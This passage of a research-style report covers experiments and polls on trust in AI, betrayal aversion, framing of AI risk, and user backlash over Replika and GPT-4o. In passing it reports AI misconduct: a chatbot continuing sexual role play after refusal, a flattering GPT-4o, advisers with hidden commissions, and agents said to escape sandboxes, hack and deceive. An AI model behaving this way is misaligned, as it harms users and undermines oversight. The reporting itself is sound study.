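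After 20 rounds of the second experiment, Kormylo began charging a fee for advice, and use of both kinds of adviser dropped almost to zero. The fee drove away students who had not been deterred by an algorithm's conflict of interest. This is awkward for proposals to make AI loyal. Aguirre and colleagues would prefer companies to sell subscriptions rather than take commissions, but if users behave like these students, companies that take commissions may outcompete those that sell subscriptions.

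### Disliking an algorithm is something else

It may seem odd that people are so relaxed about algorithms, since psychologists have written so much about algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. Their participants abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than people did.

Algorithm aversion and betrayal aversion can lead to the same choice. In the trust game, one player might give up 1 point to avoid dealing with a machine, whatever it does, but mind betrayal no more than bad luck. To trust a machine partner, she needs 7*p* to cover 2 points plus the 1 she gives up, so *p* must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. A player who doesn't mind machines but feels betrayal as a loss of 2 points needs *p* to be at least 0.44. If both refuse the same partner, an observer can't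 tell from their choices which of them dislikes machines.

When a random fault replaces the partner's choice, the two players' requirements differ. Nobody can betray the second player now, so 0.29 is enough for her. The player who dislikes machines still wants 0.43, because using the machine at all makes her uncomfortable. Kormylo's warning about accidental errors was therefore useful for distinguishing fear of betrayal from dislike of machines.

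*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) divides the reasons for algorithm aversion into beliefs and preferences. Some people think algorithms are less able than humans, and would change their minds if they saw better evidence. Others get less satisfaction from an algorithm's work even when they know it is just as good. Neither reason requires suspecting the algorithm of betrayal. A patient who insists on a human doctor because computers make mistakes, or because she thinks her case is too unusual for a machine, is worried about competence.

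People's aversion to algorithms is less consistent than its fame suggests. Antoniou showed people answers to five economics questions, attributed the answers to human economists or to chatbots, and asked whether each was correct. People did not favour the answers attributed to economists. Other researchers have reported that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. The results seem to depend on the task, and people resist algorithms most when a question calls for taste or intuition.

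Kormylo's students may have shown both aversions at once. With no warning, they used the human adviser in 42 per cent of rounds and the algorithm in 31 per cent. This looks like a mild preference for a human, though it may be chance. Once there was a conflict of interest, they used the human in 30 per cent of rounds and the algorithm in 38 per cent. Evidently, their slight dislike of machines was weaker than their dislike of being taken advantage of by a person.

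### When an AI is the other player

An adviser in Kormylo's game can cheat the participant, but the participant cannot cheat back. In other experiments the AI is an opponent or partner with its own winnings, and people do not always behave well towards it.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each side, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both sides 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A risk-neutral first player should pass if she thinks the chance of a fair response is above 0.43 (30/70). Some participants knew they were playing a person. Others read that they were playing an AI built to reason much as people do, and its moves copied those of earlier human players.

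| Trust game | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| First players who took the risk of trusting | 74% | 78% |
| First players who expected a fair response | 56% | 55% |
| Second players who responded fairly to trust | 75% | 34% |

Participants were as willing to trust the AI as to trust a stranger. If they had especially feared betrayal by a machine, fewer would probably have trusted the AI. If they had minded betrayal only when a person did it, slightly more would probably have trusted the AI, since they expected the same honesty from both. Slightly more did, but a four-point difference between two groups of about 100 people could easily be due to chance.

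Participants exploited a trusting partner more often when it was an AI. Two-thirds took the 100 points, compared with a quarter of those whose partner was human. In another game, players who had taken advantage of a generous partner felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI. Participants in the trust game continued to exploit the AI even after reading that it was earning money for an institution. People who exploit machines without guilt presumably don't think that they and the machines owe each other much, which could also make them less inclined to feel betrayed by one. None of the nine experiments tested this directly.

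A larger and more recent experiment, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), had less reassuring results. In it, 2,905 people played five standard games of trust, sharing, cooperation and coordination. In each pair, ChatGPT could make the decisions for one player, who still kept the winnings. The other player often made two choices, one that applied if a person was deciding and one that applied if ChatGPT was.

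People were less trusting, less cooperative and less generous when ChatGPT was deciding. This lowered the players' expected earnings by 6 per cent overall. Letting participants tailor ChatGPT to their own personality, with questions such as whether they valued fairness over efficiency, didn't restore trust.

These results seem to contradict those of Karpus and colleagues, who found no loss of trust in the first player's role. The two-part question may explain some of the difference. People asked what they would do with a human and with ChatGPT may feel that their answers ought to differ, whereas Karpus and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of partner. The AIs also had different reputations. In 2021 most participants would have had to imagine an AI that reasoned like a human, while by 2024 many had used ChatGPT and seen it make things up.

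Even if people do trust ChatGPT less, betrayal aversion may not be the reason. They may expect it to be less kind or find it harder to predict. Separating these explanations would require Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method, with one group stating the odds it wanted from ChatGPT and another the odds it wanted from a marble drawn at random. Dvorak and colleagues did not include the marble comparison.

In some games, players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. They behaved about as well as they did towards a person, although they expected others to use ChatGPT often, and players in these games handed it about 42 per cent of their decisions. If they had been afraid of what ChatGPT would do to them, a good chance of meeting it should have made them more careful. Their trust apparently fell only when they were certain they were dealing with a machine.

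### Does a friendlier machine change anything?

If Brandon's face made the difference in Kormylo's experiment, a more human manner should also change how people respond to a chatbot. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested part of this idea with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants, who all knew they were talking to a machine, first chatted for about four minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some had a plain, factual chatbot with a robot emoji, while others had one with a human name that used informal language, paused before replying, showed sympathy and asked friendly questions.

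Participants then played a trust game for money, in which they could give the chatbot anything from 0 to 100 points. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest one, and the samples were large enough to rule out anything but a small effect. People talked more with the warmer chatbot and rated it as more human, but not as more competent or more conscious.

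The effects on reported trust differed by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the warmer chatbot, while one of the human-like versions lowered reported trust in Japan. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these differences are tentative.

A warmer manner doesn't by itself make people hand over more money. The game didn't test whether warmth makes them fear betrayal more, because nobody in it read that the chatbot had a conflict of interest. Warmth could also increase both trust in the chatbot and fear of betrayal, and the two effects might cancel out. A clearer test would give Kormylo's algorithm a name, a voice and ten minutes of friendly conversation before revealing that it earns money by over-investing.

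### Why the games and the polls disagree

Kormylo's participants kept using an algorithm after learning that it would sometimes work against them, even though large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI.

Much of the disagreement between the experiments and the polls arises because they measure different things. In the trust game, a player's decision depends on how likely betrayal is, how much money she would lose and how much the betrayal itself would hurt. Betrayal aversion is only the last of these, while polls about extinction or loss of control are mostly about likelihood and loss. Someone can think that AI might well destroy humanity and still feel no more wronged by a disloyal algorithm than by a faulty one. Players in the experiments had little reason to fear betrayal because they knew it was rare and would cost them little.

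The risk in the games was also concrete. Participants could watch their balance, try the algorithm for one round and drop it in the next. Poll respondents have to imagine systems that do not exist yet and that they could not switch off. In a milder version of this contrast, more Americans in the ABC poll called AI bad for society than bad for themselves. If control over the risk keeps people calm, they should become warier in a game that makes them keep one adviser for all 40 rounds.

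People may also feel betrayed by the company behind an AI rather than by the AI itself, since many who distrust AI companies think of AI as a tool that does what it is told. Kormylo never named a company behind the algorithm, so participants had no one obvious to resent. However, their answers at the end of the experiment count against this explanation. Participants rated whether they had worried about being misled, without having to say by whom. Those who blamed the unseen designers should have reported more worry after reading about the conflict of interest, but people with the algorithm did not. Naming a well-known AI company in the warning would test the idea properly.

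Social cues remain a plausible explanation for the contrast between Brandon and the algorithm, although the trust game with the friendly chatbot provides little evidence for this. But social cues can't explain the poll results, because the systems people fear most in polls also have no face.

The hotel assistant is most troubling because the traveller doesn't know about the commission, and none of these games reproduces that. Kormylo told participants about the conflict of interest in advance and reminded them in every round, so they could allow for it in their decisions. Keeping the algorithm was sensible because it still invested better than they did. People may react very differently if they rely on an adviser for months and then learn that it was earning money at their expense.

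## Experiments on framing: what makes the fear grow or shrink

Kormylo put people off a human adviser by telling them that the adviser had something to gain. Other researchers have varied what people read about AI in general to find out which texts make readers more afraid. Framing means presenting a subject in words or stories that emphasize some aspects and leave out others. It also affects polls, where a different question can move the answers by 30 points. Experiments have an advantage over comparisons between polls because, when people are randomly assigned a text and all answer the same questions, only the text or luck can explain a difference between the groups.

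### When a text describes AI as thinking

Critics fear that human-like verbs in news about AI lead readers to see a mind where there is only software. Betty Li Hou and three colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States through Prolific. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. Hou and colleagues dropped everyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815.

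Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. Each explanation had a human-like version and a plain version. In the human-like text on language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the plain text changes to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

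The researchers compared 13 measures, covering who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. They judged the results by Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. By the usual convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence for an effect, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one below a third is evidence against an effect. Values between a third and 3 are inconclusive.

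Human-like wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on the teacher measure, but one weak result among 13 could easily be luck. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive for language models alone.

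The edits to the texts on recommendation systems removed human verbs and also changed who was doing the influencing. In the human-like version, the systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy and watch, while in the plain version "companies use them" to do it. The plain version thus gave the active role to companies with something to sell, much like the company behind the hotel assistant. Yet the evidence favoured no difference between the versions in how much readers blamed developers or the system. If readers had judged responsibility from the grammar, those with the plain text should have blamed developers more and the system less.

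Hou and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, researchers labelled the AI in cars either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Philosophers consider this distinction very important, but overall the choice of label did not change what people thought of the product.

Of the 200 people who read the plain text on language models, 38 failed the comprehension test, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one. Dropping them meant the groups were no longer fully random, a small flaw that is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. A more serious limit is that participants read the altered wording once, after years of seeing human-like wording in the news. Hou and colleagues accept that the effect might build up slowly, or be too small to detect with 815 people but still matter across a whole population.

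### Reading about catastrophe

After reading the Doomsday packet, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). Someone who had thought an effect on confidence as likely as not should now be about 97 per cent sure of one (36.87 / 37.87). The evidence favoured no change in the blame participants assigned to users and developers.

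Surprisingly, the packet's effect on belief in loss of control was inconclusive. One statement on this subject was that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, and one might expect eight pages on catastrophe to make that more believable. The analysis included only 97 readers of the packet, so it could have missed a modest effect. Readers may also have become gloomier about AI without becoming more convinced that it would escape human control.

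The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Hou and colleagues could have corrected for this by comparing these participants with those who had read neutral articles, but they only compared the participants' answers before and after the reading. The result on society is more reliable because the question was the same both times, although some participants may have guessed what answer the researchers expected after reading so many pages of warnings.

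Before and after reading, participants also wrote a description of a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like expressions they used. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the Doomsday packet increased the count, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which would raise the probability of an effect from 50 per cent to only about 73 per cent. In the next paragraph they call a factor of 2.893 "weak", which is the usual label for both figures. Either the number or the word "strong" may be a slip. On the reported figure, the idea that frightening articles make people talk about AI in more human terms has only weak support.

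### Do stories of doom distract people?

Some critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

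Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between topics would not distort the comparison. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

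Headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about what would result if one reader in four moved up a single step and nobody else moved. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

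If headlines about existential risk distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

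Only the −0.42 from the second experiment suggests that doom stories distract people from ordinary harms, and it just missed the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the stories might still have distracted British readers, though there is no obvious reason why they would. The only increase in the table that clearly passed the corrected threshold was the +0.18 from the first experiment. If anything, reading about catastrophe made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could do ordinary harm too.

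Regardless of what they had read, participants thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if taken literally, because few people can think misinformation is as serious as the end of humanity. Perhaps the scale left too little room to show the difference, or perhaps participants could not quite picture the catastrophe.

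#### Attention in politics

Torben Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In shortened form it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
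2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does, and that it explains the fear too. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, though readers can check the reasoning without relying on his neutrality.

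These replies show only that the critics have not proved their case; the critics could still be right. Money and attention could have shifted for several reasons at once, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2023 without the warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle the matter either, because the first premise is about effects on institutions, not on what newspaper readers think. A person can worry about two things at once, and the polls suggest that many do, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing. Research funding and regulators' time are also limited. Hoes was careful on this point, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

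Critics of talk about AI doomsday often have elites in mind. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to such talk. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics complained that people at Stanford and similar universities obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Testing this complaint would mean following grants, careers and draft laws over several years. Newspapers, at least, do not seem to have neglected present harms, since only a small share of their articles about harm from AI mention existential risks.

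### Losing control without a rebellion

The headlines about existential risk follow a familiar story in which machines escape human control. People can also feel they are losing control when a machine does exactly what officials bought it to do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed the answers of 1,198 people in Britain who read short descriptions of how the state might process taxes, approve welfare benefits and assess whether a suspect should get bail.

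The researchers borrowed their theory from political science, which has long studied what happens when a "principal" hands a task to an "agent" whom she cannot fully supervise. A human agent may neglect the work because he has interests of his own. Wuttke and colleagues assume that AI has none, but point out that its results can still depart from the principal's goals if the training data are biased or someone has defined its objective badly. They identified three problems that would make such departures hard to correct:

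- dependency, when the state has lost the human staff who could take the work back;
- a lack of transparency, when people can't tell how the system reaches its decisions;
- a lack of contestability, when people can't effectively challenge those decisions.

Each participant read one description for each of the three policy areas and couldn't click past it for 30 seconds. In some descriptions, people did the work, as they do now. In others, AI did it faster and better. The rest included the same benefits of AI and added a paragraph about one of the three problems. Participants then rated statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

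| Description | Felt loss of control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does the work, benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependency | 5.43 |
| AI, with a lack of transparency | 5.43 |
| AI, with decisions that people can't contest | 5.36 |

Just reading that an AI did the work, and did it well, raised participants' feeling of lost control by 0.36 points. Adding the paragraph about dependency raised it by another 0.93. The share of answers on the "losing control" side of the scale was 45.4 per cent when people did the work, and 81.6 per cent when an AI did it and the text included the dependency paragraph. About two-thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI, whichever problem they had read about.

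Trust in government, by contrast, rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when participants read only about the benefits, and fell below its starting point when they also read about a problem. The rise may have little to do with loyalty. Wuttke and colleagues measured trust with two statements, one about whether the government acts in citizens' best interests and the other about whether it makes quick and good decisions. A text about faster tax returns could easily raise scores on the second without persuading anyone of the first.

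The large effects call for some caution because the texts came close to supplying the answers. People who have just read that officials could not manage without the AI, and that this would be hard to reverse, are likely to agree that "we are losing control". The text about benefits gave no such hint, so its smaller effect is better evidence. Wuttke and colleagues connect that effect with the "uncanny valley", the unease that almost-human robots cause, but tax office software does not look almost human. A simpler explanation is that people feel they could argue with an official but not with software.

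The descriptions contain no hostile machine, but a state that cannot take a task back from an AI has lost control of the AI in the ordinary sense. Poll respondents who say they fear losing control of AI may mean something closer to this than to *The Terminator*. If so, more loyal AI systems would not be enough to reassure them, because they would still want someone to be able to overrule the system.

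### Which warnings people respond to

Campaigners care about framing because they want people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each person saw every message about three times.

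Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

One of the least popular messages was about a trusted AI that let its user down: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its poor result to its storytelling style. One message can't show that people are unmoved by betrayal. Most participants had probably never used an AI as a therapist, and a similar message about a bank's assistant or a child's homework helper might have done better.

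The method measures which message people prefer and can't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. Some theme has to come last even if every message alarms people, so the weak result for extinction messages is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe raise readers' estimates of what AI could do. People may believe such a warning and still find a threat to their job a better reason to write to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages do poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. These are plausible, but the message test did not compare them. The researchers also work for or with organisations that want the public to mobilise, so they have a stake in finding the most effective message, though no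 obvious stake in which message that is.

In the summer of 2026, campaigners gained a concrete example of AI agents acting against people's wishes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard messages. The consultancy concluded that one storyline worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It starts with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to OpenAI's agents escaping their "sandbox", hacking others and deceiving people, and only then turns to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and no group heard the same story without the hacking, so the results can't show how much the hacking contributed. But the order fits the earlier message test, since the story raises extinction only after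 dangers closer to home.

Frightening people and winning their support for a policy may take different messages. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports on an older experiment in which an Oxford student compared emotional appeals about existential risk with 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see a risk, but convincing them that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. This may help explain people like Theusch, the truck driver, who was worried about where the technology was going and thought he had no control over it.

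Pictures of killer robots may affect opinions of AI less than one would expect. In an older experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues on a nationally representative American sample, some participants read about AI as social progress and others read about it as a Pandora's box. Those who read about progress were more supportive of AI. Images of menacing film AIs did not change opinions by themselves, but they did when combined with the text. An editor who puts a picture of the Terminator above a calm article may therefore frighten readers less than one who puts it above an alarming article, although the experiment measured support for developing, funding or banning AI, not fear directly.

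Messages can also make people more favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agree increased their support for AI with social benefits. Such a message would be harder to write about the risk of extinction, because researchers' estimates of it differ enormously.

### One text, read once

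Hou, Hoes, Wuttke and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, so anything unusual about its members could affect all their results. People who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with computers than average, and may use AI more. In Annenberg's poll, heavy users of AI were the least worried about it. Prolific's members might therefore be harder to frighten than other people, or have more room to become worried.

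All three teams also measured opinions only in the same session as the reading. A rise of a quarter of a point might disappear by the next morning, or it might grow if the same person reads ten more such headlines that month. Repeating the questions a week later would be cheap, since Prolific lets researchers invite the same people back.

A rough comparison with the polls suggests caution in applying these results to the public. The 97 readers of the Doomsday packet became clearly more negative about AI in less than an hour, yet several months of real news about rogue agents hardly changed the balance of opinion in the country. Participants in an experiment have to read the text, and Hou's also had to pass a test on it, whereas most people just see a headline among other items. News consumers also hear from people who dismiss the warnings. And the people most easily frightened by such stories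 may already have been frightened by earlier ones.

None of the researchers asked participants whether an AI might take someone else's side against its own user. A direct test would tell all participants that an assistant chose the same bad hotel room, and vary only whether the reason was a mistake, a commission or the assistant's own goal. Kormylo's warnings were similar to the first two versions, but his participants were choosing an adviser for themselves. Nobody seems to have tested all three versions on people reading the news.

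Outside experiments, people also choose what they read, and those who seek out warnings already differ from everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. When a student association surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 per cent agreed with the same statement about priorities. The event may have persuaded some of its audience, but much of the difference between the two groups probably existed beforehand.

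## Recorded cases: users who felt betrayed and agents that overstepped

For three years a man named Butterworth had a romance with Lily Rose, a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and they were "married" in the app. Early in February 2023 Lily Rose began to rebuff him, which he experienced as rejection by his wife. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that Replika had removed erotic role play, and that its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the app no longer allowed adult content.

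Unlike people in the framing experiments, who read about AI in general, Butterworth was describing his own life. Researchers have since collected thousands of posts by people with similar complaints.

### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, because of reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play worldwide, without telling users. Chatbots that used to take part in such role play now replied, "let's change the subject".

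In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) gathered 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit forums about Replika from January and February 2023. They used software to label each post's mood and search for particular words.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
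| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

People posted four times as often after the change, so percentages are a fairer guide than counts. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems grew fivefold but stayed below 1%, while the share mentioning refunds grew more than 30-fold. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and updates in general probably don't explain the increase. But the software's mood labels were imprecise. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad, only 65 explicitly expressed sadness.

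Users seem to have held the company responsible for the chatbot's rejections. Posts containing "rejection", "refund" or "company" were among the most negative. One user quoted by Vice complained, "We need to know you care and that you want us as customers." Users also collected Replika advertisements that had promised flirting and role play, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. If the company had led people to pay for something and then withdrew it without telling them, their complaint doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can be disloyal.

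This evidence about blame is indirect, because De Freitas and colleagues counted words that appeared together and did not sort posts by whom the writer accused. Some users did complain about the chatbots' behaviour. A month before the change, Vice's reporters heard from people whose Replikas made unwanted sexual advances, including a man whose chatbot tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop.

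De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which people who used companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their old companion, on a scale up to 100. In the first, with 320 users, the average was 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but the company let users go back to the old version. In the second, with 302 users, some read that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love with over 600 other users". They agreed that this version was technically more capable, but their average mourning rating was 40, compared with 14 for no change. The researchers asked about mourning, the value of the app and whether the companion was still the same one. They didn't ask whether users felt betrayed, though a human partner with 600 other lovers would be an obvious case of betrayal.

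Replika gave role play back in March 2023 to people who had joined before February.

### GPT-4o and the company that withdrew it

OpenAI upset users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

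Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post. About 27 per cent showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent showed dependence on it for work, and some showed both. Well over half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

Users who wrote of betrayal and cruelty were accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. "This feels cruel, Sam," one wrote. Another asked fellow users to be kind to the replacement model, because "it's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". Users also criticised GPT-5 for being cold or evasive, and a student told Altman that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The friend was GPT-4o, the model it replaced, which the student was not accusing of anything.

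Lai also searched the posts for words about losing choice. Posts with such words were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28 per cent compared with 15 per cent), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. Losing a choice and losing a friend seem to be separate grievances, though the word lists missed many relevant posts.

A much larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), followed the protest for eight months. It collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages and used a language model to sort them by theme. The largest theme was OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company, with 15.3 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to sort, followed by experiences with GPT-4o, with 14.9 per cent. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust in it, emotional support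 or the continuity of a relationship, and these users felt let down by OpenAI rather than by the model.

Both studies drew on posts under a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return, so they were unlikely to include people who thought the model had betrayed them. Both samples also depend on a small number of very active people. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts posted almost ten times each on average. Wu, an independent researcher, used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into eight themes, and nearly a quarter fitted none of them.

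OpenAI had reasons to be more critical of GPT-4o than these users were. It had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 for being too flattering, and it later described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. In November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". If flattery serves the company's interest in keeping people engaged, as Lange argues, the GPT-4o that users saw as loyal may have been less loyal to them than GPT-5, which they resented.

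*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites another researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. Bostrom expected AI systems to resist being switched off, but in GPT-4o's case it was users who resisted. The paper tested the claim that the newer models are colder and concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

In September 2025 users discovered that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this practice, which OpenAI had announced as a safety measure a few weeks earlier. People who had chosen GPT-4o as a confidant could therefore lose access to it when they most wanted to talk to it.

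### The diary and the police

Replika and GPT-4o users objected when companies took away a feature or model. Other disputes are about whose interests an assistant's maker serves while the assistant is working normally.

In late September 2026 police in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman over what she had written to Claude. According to the arrest report, she said on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and mentioned a new gun the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* found court records of a felony charge for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. She told investigators that she had used Claude as a kind of diary and denied planning an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The court has not yet ruled.

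A human reviewer, not Claude, reported the woman to the police. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged her message and passed it to the reviewer, who judged the threat credible, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Anthropic's privacy policy allows such disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is necessary to prevent serious harm.

Whether Anthropic betrayed her depends on what she could reasonably have expected. She may have assumed that Claude was like a paper diary, which no one reviews. But someone who tells a therapist that she plans a shooting can't count on the therapist to keep it secret either, and the safety of the sheriff's deputies also mattered. Aguirre and colleagues would probably object that a clause in a privacy policy is a poor way to tell people who might read their words. She seems to have overlooked that someone else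 might read hers, and the charge may depend on that, because Florida's law covers only threats made in a way that another person may see.

Tom's Hardware counts at least three conversations of this kind that reached the police between August and early October. In San Francisco, Anthropic reported a user who had threatened its chief executive in a chat, and the police made no arrest. OpenAI's best-known case began earlier, in March. Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reports that Darren Zhou told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, a decision few people would oppose. He pleaded guilty in August, and the judge put him on probation for eight years.

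OpenAI has also drawn the opposite complaint. British Columbia is suing the company for failing to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting in the province. Months earlier, OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence but decided they did not meet its threshold for reporting. A company that reads chats for danger will betray some users' confidence if it reports too much and fail to protect other people if it reports too little. A company that doesn't read them avoids betraying users this way but will miss more threats.

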